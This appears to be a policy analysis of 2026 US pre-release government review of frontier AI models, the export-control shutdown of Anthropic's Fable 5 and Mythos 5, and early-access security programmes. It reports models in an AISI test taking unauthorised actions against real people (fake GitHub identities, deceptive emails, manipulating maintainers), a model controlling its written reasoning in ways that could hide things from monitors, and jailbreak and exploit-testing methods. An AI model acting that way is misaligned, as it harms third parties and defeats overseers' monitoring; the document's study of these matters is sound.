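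They also heard that, in Axios's words, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, the restriction matters a good deal because AI companies use unreleased models to write code and do research. It would also cover internal use, which many earlier AI regulation proposals left out. OpenAI already imposed a milder version on itself with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and go through an initial period of restricted use before more of the company's staff could use it as a coding agent.

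The government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports often left out this earlier release to partners. For example, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) described a review 30 days before a full public release. Under the order, a company that gives officials a model on September 1 could give it to a power company or a bank on October 1. The public would get it later, and the order sets no minimum or maximum time between the two releases.

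The difference matters most to defenders. Those who do not work for the government do not have the model during the 30 days, so their head start is only as long as the stage that follows. A company could comply fully whether it gave its partners two days of access or two months.

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, observed that the order does not expressly state what the period is for. Press coverage suggested that officials would use it to find and address vulnerabilities before release. De Mooy found no rule for when the period starts, when officials may extend it or what happens when it ends. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

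OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the wait before public release can work, although it came before the framework was finished. OpenAI showed officials the model's abilities before it opened the limited preview on June 26. News that the administration had cleared a broad launch came on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress. The preview had lasted 12 days by then, not counting any time officials spent with the model beforehand.

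### Fourteen, 30 or 90 days

The draft order that the White House abandoned in May would have allowed 90 days for review, while OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, gives both numbers but notes that the White House never confirmed the companies' position. It also calls the 90-day review mandatory. This is probably wrong, since Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, described the planned order as a voluntary framework. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that the draft had several layers of government review, first to decide whether a model was covered and then to assess it.

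Two weeks is enough to learn a lot about what a model can do. Astra's most demanding exploit in OpenAI's tests, against a web browser, took 41 hours of work in two stages, and testers can run many attempts in parallel. Competitors would advance little in that time. At the rate METR measured, the length of task the best models can handle grows by about 9% in 14 days, less than half the growth in 30 days.

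Repairing a problem is slower. If testers find a way around the safeguards, the developer has to change the model or its classifiers, check that the change does not block ordinary work, and submit the new version for another round of testing. Fixing the software flaws that the model discovers takes even longer, and the maintainers of that software may need the full 90 days. A fair choice between the three periods would depend on which of these jobs the government wants to finish before release, which the order does not specify.

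### Measuring what a model can do

Because the benchmark is classified, the published tests by developers and their contractors are the best guide to how such measurements work. They range from tests on old, known flaws to tests on real products with undiscovered flaws.

ExploitBench is one of the easier tests because the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model must then build an attack. A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. A model that shows eight of them in five attempts at a flaw scores 50% for that flaw, and one that takes full control even once scores 100%. Partial credit helps testers notice improvement before a model can complete an attack, which helps governments anticipate more capable models.

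To guard against memorised answers, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. ExploitGym, a larger public test with 869 challenges, gives no partial credit. The model has to break into a remote machine and retrieve a hidden code, and a second AI model checks that it used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut.

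The hardest tests use real, well-protected software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and told it to develop an attack. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the commercial version. Astra adapted the attack to the commercial version in another 12 hours. It also took control of an operating system's kernel, the core that manages the rest of the machine, in under 12 hours.

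The security firm Irregular got a more modest result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different test conditions may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI's experts ran Astra at its highest reasoning setting with web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. Applying a capability threshold requires knowing whether a model can break well-protected systems, and two competent groups of testers reached different answers about the same model in the same season.

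OpenAI calls such results a lower bound, because better prompts, better tools or a longer run might reveal more. For the same reason, a government that tests a model for a few weeks cannot prove that the model lacks an ability, although seeing the ability once would prove that the model has it.

### Measuring safeguards

Testers usually switch off the safeguard classifiers to find out what a model can do, and sometimes use a version that never refuses. To test the safeguards, they have to switch them back on and try to get past them.

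The simplest method uses a fixed set of known bypass prompts. Testers count how many the model refuses, and repeat the set after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. OpenAI generated such prompts by instructing other AI models to attack Astra. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra could also resist attacks from a model it had not been trained against.

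Fixed prompts are still easier to resist than a real adversary, who reads the model's answer and changes approach. Testers therefore also use attackers that adapt over a long conversation and get a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it resists every attempt, so a model that resists the first may still fail within a hundred. OpenAI reported that Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test. It ran the tests without the additional classifiers that protect the public product.

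A simple calculation shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to bypass the safeguards and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.3% per attempt, the chance of such a clean run would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%.

If testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same holds for any large number of attempts, so a clean test gives good assurance only against attackers who make far fewer attempts than the testers did. A popular model's millions of users can together make many more attempts than a review team can in a few weeks.

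Astra answered safely 99.8% of the time on OpenAI's most severe biology prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 attempts would still have about an 86% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. The classifiers that run alongside the public model should lower that chance. OpenAI argues that one unsafe answer is not enough to build a biological weapon, because the person would need repeated help at many stages. That argument is less reassuring for hacking, where a single working exploit can do serious damage.

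Real attempts aren't independent either, which mostly favours the attacker. People learn from failures, share what works, and try again when the developer changes the product. They can also spread a prohibited task over several sessions or accounts so each request looks harmless. Once someone publishes a bypass, others can succeed on the first try. In a short review, testers can find bypasses, get them fixed, and estimate how much effort it will take to find the next one. They can't prove that none remain, so a government that required such proof before release would never approve a model.

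### What government testers have published

CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations by the time its testing programme expanded in May, including some of models that companies had not released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In June, reports emerged that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Ted Budd asked about them in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI's results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 still became public in July, but they do not help Americans judge how their own government reviews American models.

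Britain's AISI has been more open. It has published its tests of Mythos Preview and its comparisons of open and closed models, and it let OpenAI publish the results of its Astra evaluation on launch day. That evaluation covered how well people can monitor the model. In one test, AISI told Astra to follow rules about what its written reasoning could contain. Astra complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its reasoning this way could hide things from anyone who monitors it by reading that reasoning.

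AISI reported that it had limited testing time and could not complete the tests in which Astra would act on its own over many steps, so it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitoring in practice. These gaps remained even though AISI had one of the best government testing teams in the world and the company cooperated.

Testing can cause harm. During AISI's cyber evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the maintainers of real projects. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards, which is normal when measuring a model's full ability, but it did not fully understand why they moved on to real targets. It is now building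 network controls and live monitoring, which any American agency running the same kind of test would also need.

### The secret framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies had commented on a draft, but at the August briefing they could not scan or photograph the final document. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that a month later they were working largely from memory. Smaller companies that were not invited had not seen the final document.

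Attendees reported that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework defined neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One person familiar with the process described the definition as the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. If a model has to meet all three conditions, the table's hypothetical model that equals Mythos Preview would not be reviewed, however well it could hack, because better models exist. It is also unclear how this definition fits with the NSA's classified threshold, which the order bases on cyber capability alone.

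Officials can accept that kind of understanding with five or six large companies they speak to every week, but it is a poor guide for a company approaching the frontier for the first time. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a source saying that the system relies on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A newcomer has no such relationship with officials to protect or learn from.

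The administration's defenders said the framework was secret for national security reasons and because it was likely to change, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that officials might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chilson has the better argument. Companies can revise a public document as easily as a secret one, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing how many days a review lasts or which office runs it.

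The benchmark and its pass mark are secret, and the framework's text was also secret when Conner wrote in mid-October. As of August, the administration had not disclosed which companies were taking part or which organisations would be trusted partners. In September, companies still had no clear answer about how to approach the government or who would have access to their models. De Mooy proposes letting officials keep specific technical findings classified but requiring them to publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

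OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a month after the briefing. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking features for a small group of trusted testers. The sequence resembles the one in the executive order, but a company could choose it for its own reasons, and OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for a model it had rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes the rating, the jailbreak testing and the new monitoring but doesn't mention a government review. A review may still have taken place, but a customer reading the summary could not tell whether American officials had tested the model, for how long, or whether they had asked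 OpenAI to change anything.

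## The legal power to stop a release

The voluntary framework gives officials no power to stop a developer from releasing a model. But ten days after President Trump ordered the framework, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market with export-control law, which it more often uses to keep advanced chips away from China. The models had already been out for three days, and the department had no procedure for approving them before release.

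### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

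Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found prompts that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they urged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials.

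An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived shortly after 5 p.m., required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m., neither model was available to any user.

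The letter ordered Anthropic to cut off everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. An email address and a payment card don't prove citizenship, and many requests reach a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could apply to internal tools and automated agents that pass requests to the model. For example, an American hospital with Fable 5 in its records system might have had to check the nationality of every nurse who used it. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

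Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials knew this would happen and used export law to get a complete shutdown. The 1 p.m. call supports that reading. If the Anthropic source described it correctly, officials first asked the company to take the models down entirely, and turned to a nationality rule only after it did not comply.

### Two accounts of the order

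The administration blamed Anthropic for the controls. David Sacks, who still advised the White House on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the new executive order.

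Officials also worried about Chinese access. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, but it did not report what evidence they had, as Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

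These worries help explain why the letter included Mythos 5. Mythos 5 users already had the model with fewer safeguards, so doubts about who they were would matter far more than a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that officials never properly explained their concern. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the shutdown, said the government's evidence was verbal. It also said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that it had turned up a few simple, already known vulnerabilities.

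When the dispute ended, Anthropic published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.5, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own older Opus 4.8 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government had badly overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask, and that a model has to answer those to be useful for defence.

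The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the flaw was. Anthropic named the models in its comparison, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it, while the government has published no technical case. Officials may have had secret evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

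It is harder to judge who behaved badly on June 12. Anthropic openly argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people, so Sacks is probably right that it declined to take Fable 5 down. Declining to withdraw the model is different from declining to repair it, and the company had a repair ready within three weeks. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was easy to reach. Officials said the company had told them he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

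Many people suspected another motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection with the export order, and an administration official said that other companies' models did not surpass Mythos. Ten days later OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber with comparable abilities and met far less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). OpenAI aimed it at security companies and researchers, which might explain why officials treated it differently from Fable 5. But that doesn't explain the treatment of Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

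Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. In April the company had called its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had ended without a deal. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, when it first raised its concerns with the company, whether it had tested other models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the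 order.

Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. His second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, as Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick wrote that work with the company had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 remained under the order. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because the government could approve its users by name.

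On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said that in return Anthropic had promised to find and address security problems, report malicious use to officials, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests.

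Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and provide staff to help test them. It will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for joint research and work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard. Anthropic described some of this as a continuation of earlier work. But the first commitment is close to the early access that the executive order made voluntary, and Anthropic announced it on the day the department lifted its order.

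### What export law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS, which Kessler runs, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Ordinarily a company looks up its product on a published control list, checks the destination and applies for a licence if it needs one.

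An is-informed letter is much quicker. BIS uses it to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a named item, and the requirement takes effect at once, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that BIS does not need their formal approval to send a letter and that no interagency review took place in this case.

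Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members pointed out that this section also calls for consultation between agencies and public notice, and asked whether the department had done either. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

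Neither the cybersecurity concerns nor Jassy's conversation with officials appeared in the letter, according to Gizmodo. The regulation concerns Russian and Chinese military intelligence, but the department's use of it also cut off British hospitals and Canadian programmers. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no earlier case in which the department had used this regulation to restrict every foreign person.

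The best defence of such a broad order is that officials had to act quickly. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later, as the export lawyer Loveless put it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. A narrower order might also have achieved little, because Anthropic already prohibited use from within China and a determined intelligence service could open an account through another country. These reasons could justify a broad suspension for a few days while experts examined the report, but they are less convincing for one that lasted 18 days without a published explanation.

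### Whether using a model is an export

Export law usually applies when something crosses a border, but it also recognises deemed exports. If an American company gives a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats that as an export to China. Lutnick's letter applied the idea to AI models, so a French student in Boston would have needed a licence to ask Fable 5 a question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered whether the government might be controlling the model's weights, its answers or any use of it.

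Export controls fit model weights most easily, because sending the file abroad looks like an ordinary technology export. A Biden-era rule had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. When a customer uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein noted that these employees might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

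Some of a model's answers could also count as technology, which the regulations define broadly as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. For example, code that attacks a power station might qualify if it helps someone use controlled hacking software. But the letter named the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled items that they would help someone make.

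That leaves use of the model, which the letter restricted in practice. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but that possibility doesn't make it a release.

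BIS itself had taken this view of cloud services in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. It told companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. That suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

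The government's strongest reply is that access to a model allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on huge numbers of answers from a better one. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, then access does transfer something valuable. It would be awkward for Anthropic to deny this because it has repeatedly warned that Chinese companies distill its models. But because distillation requires so many answers, the argument supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on all use.

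Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later assessments were harsher. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". The objections to treating remote use as an export look stronger than the case for it, mainly because the department had said for years that remote use was not an export. If a court accepted the department's new reading, the effects would go far beyond Anthropic. Mayer Brown expects that other cloud products that use AI to find software flaws could then need licences too.

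Other laws offer no easy substitute. The president can restrict transactions with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Treasury already uses it to limit some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has excluded "informational materials" from the act, and an AI model's answers may well fall under that exception.

### How far courts can review an order

The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for lawyers. It had been building Fable 5 into its products, and its developers in Canada lost access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to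 Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

Short orders are likely to end without a final court ruling on whether they were legal. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), a company challenged a State Department policy of denying it export licences. The department ended the policy while the case was before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The court then dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, and cancelled the lower court's judgment. The government also argued that the case was moot in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, after it stopped applying the State Department's arms-export rules to files for 3-D-printed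 guns. Courts can still hear a case if the agency could easily do the same thing again. But a customer who has the product back has little reason to keep paying lawyers, and a developer needs the same officials' goodwill for its next launch.

Even in a live case, a court's review would be limited. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let courts overturn an agency's action as arbitrary. Challengers can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. A judge could therefore decide whether remote use is an export, but probably not whether Amazon's jailbreak was serious enough to justify the order, which is what Anthropic and the administration disagreed about.

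A company can also claim that the government punished it for its views. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's sanctions in the separate dispute over the "supply chain risk" label, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the company in court. EFF calls those sanctions retaliation for Anthropic's public refusal to accept certain military uses. Anyone making the same claim about the export order would have to show that officials acted because of the earlier dispute rather than Amazon's report.

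### Prior restraint and the encryption case

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech or publication before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment. The argument that this protection extends to software comes from a 1990s dispute over encryption.

In the mid-1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the software online could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). In *Bernstein v. United States*, a district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed,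 by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered no proper review by a court.

People often overstate this victory. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. The opinion is therefore not binding. The panel had also called its ruling narrow and had not extended it to all software.

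Lutnick's letter would do badly under the panel's standards because it gave no detailed reasons and the public never saw any criteria for lifting the restriction. But Anthropic would have difficulty relying on Bernstein's case, because he wanted to publish code that other people could read. Fable 5's customers pay to use a model that Anthropic runs and never receive its code, and governments regulate many services without censoring anyone.

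Speech arguments about hosted models therefore rely more on the models' answers. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects text from language models, but probably not the weights. It concludes that limits on either API access or open release would be prior restraint. The Fable 5 order gives this view some support, because the shutdown blocked essays and translations along with exploits. The government could argue that it was restricting what a tool can do to computers, not what anyone may say, and that customers could still use Anthropic's other models. A court might accept that argument for an order aimed at hacking, but an order to withdraw a model because of the political opinions in its answers would be harder to defend.

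### Whether the result is licensing

Section 3(c) of the June 2 executive order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Center for American Progress said the administration's later actions starkly contradicted that sentence. In July, a White House official relied on the same sentence to deny that OpenAI had needed approval for GPT-5.6. The official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.

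Both sides overstate the effect of the sentence in section 3(c). It keeps section 3 from being read as granting licensing power, but it does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws. Section 5 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, preserves those powers and states that the order gives nobody a right to sue. Lutnick's letter relied on the 2018 act, so it did not violate the order, and section 3(c) would not protect a developer from another letter like it.

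The White House denial is accurate for a developer that has not received a letter, such as OpenAI, which could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. The denial was not accurate for Anthropic, which from June 12 to June 30 needed a licence to offer Fable 5 to foreigners. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal.

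The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence of whether other developers feel free to refuse. Less than two weeks after the Fable 5 shutdown, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the new model's launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open release but agreed to a limited one. Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" and publicly called the change bad news.

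OpenAI may have acted for reasons other than fear, since it had already been working with officials on the release and may have wanted to help shape the permanent process. But officials had made the alternative clear. One told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, BIS, told the House committee that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the executive order's route. After a warning like that, a developer can't treat the route as entirely optional.

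"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July, though it makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. Under an ordinary licensing law, a developer can apply, knows roughly what standard it has to meet and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic had none of these when it launched Fable 5. Transformer called the arrangement the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Some critics of the order still want the government to have the power to block releases. Anthropic supports a legal process for blocking unsafe ones, and the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos too.

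Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could also discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Anthropic had told officials its plans in advance and let them test the safeguards, and it still got only 90 minutes' notice. But a developer that says nothing risks getting a letter after launch, when withdrawing the model is far more disruptive than a delay would have been. OpenAI chose to accept the delay.

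## Who gets access before the public

While OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from the public, a small group of organisations could already use it. Under staged access, officials get a new model first, then selected organisations, then everyone else. The June executive order sets out the same sequence, but Anthropic and OpenAI had been running early-access schemes since the spring, and the companies mostly chose the participants themselves.

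### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, the day it announced Mythos Preview, and gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software. They mainly used it to search their own code for flaws. An organisation that finds a flaw in its own product can confirm it, write the fix and ship it without persuading anyone else to act.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May 22, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in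 total.

On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, which would bring the total to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Besides searching for flaws, members could use the model to write patches, simulate attacks on their own systems, detect intruders and rewrite old programs in languages that prevent memory errors.

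Anthropic itself also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75.

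The number of fixes still looked low in late summer. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's public ledger of flaws with its other figures, almost five months into the project. The ledger included 2,736 of 26,153 findings and listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed. The higher figure is 1.6% of all findings, though many of the rest were minor or unchecked. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but took the figures from Anthropic's records.

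In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) had already complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Withholding details until a patch is out is normal practice, but it doesn't explain why the ledger and the dashboard differ on patches that already exist.

Customers who owned their code did much better at patching flaws, even with a weaker model. In three weeks they patched over 2,100 using Claude Security, a product that ran the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the customers' flaws were.

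### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May with three levels of access, according to The Hacker News (2026): GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive model for simulated attacks and controlled testing. Organisations had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales team.

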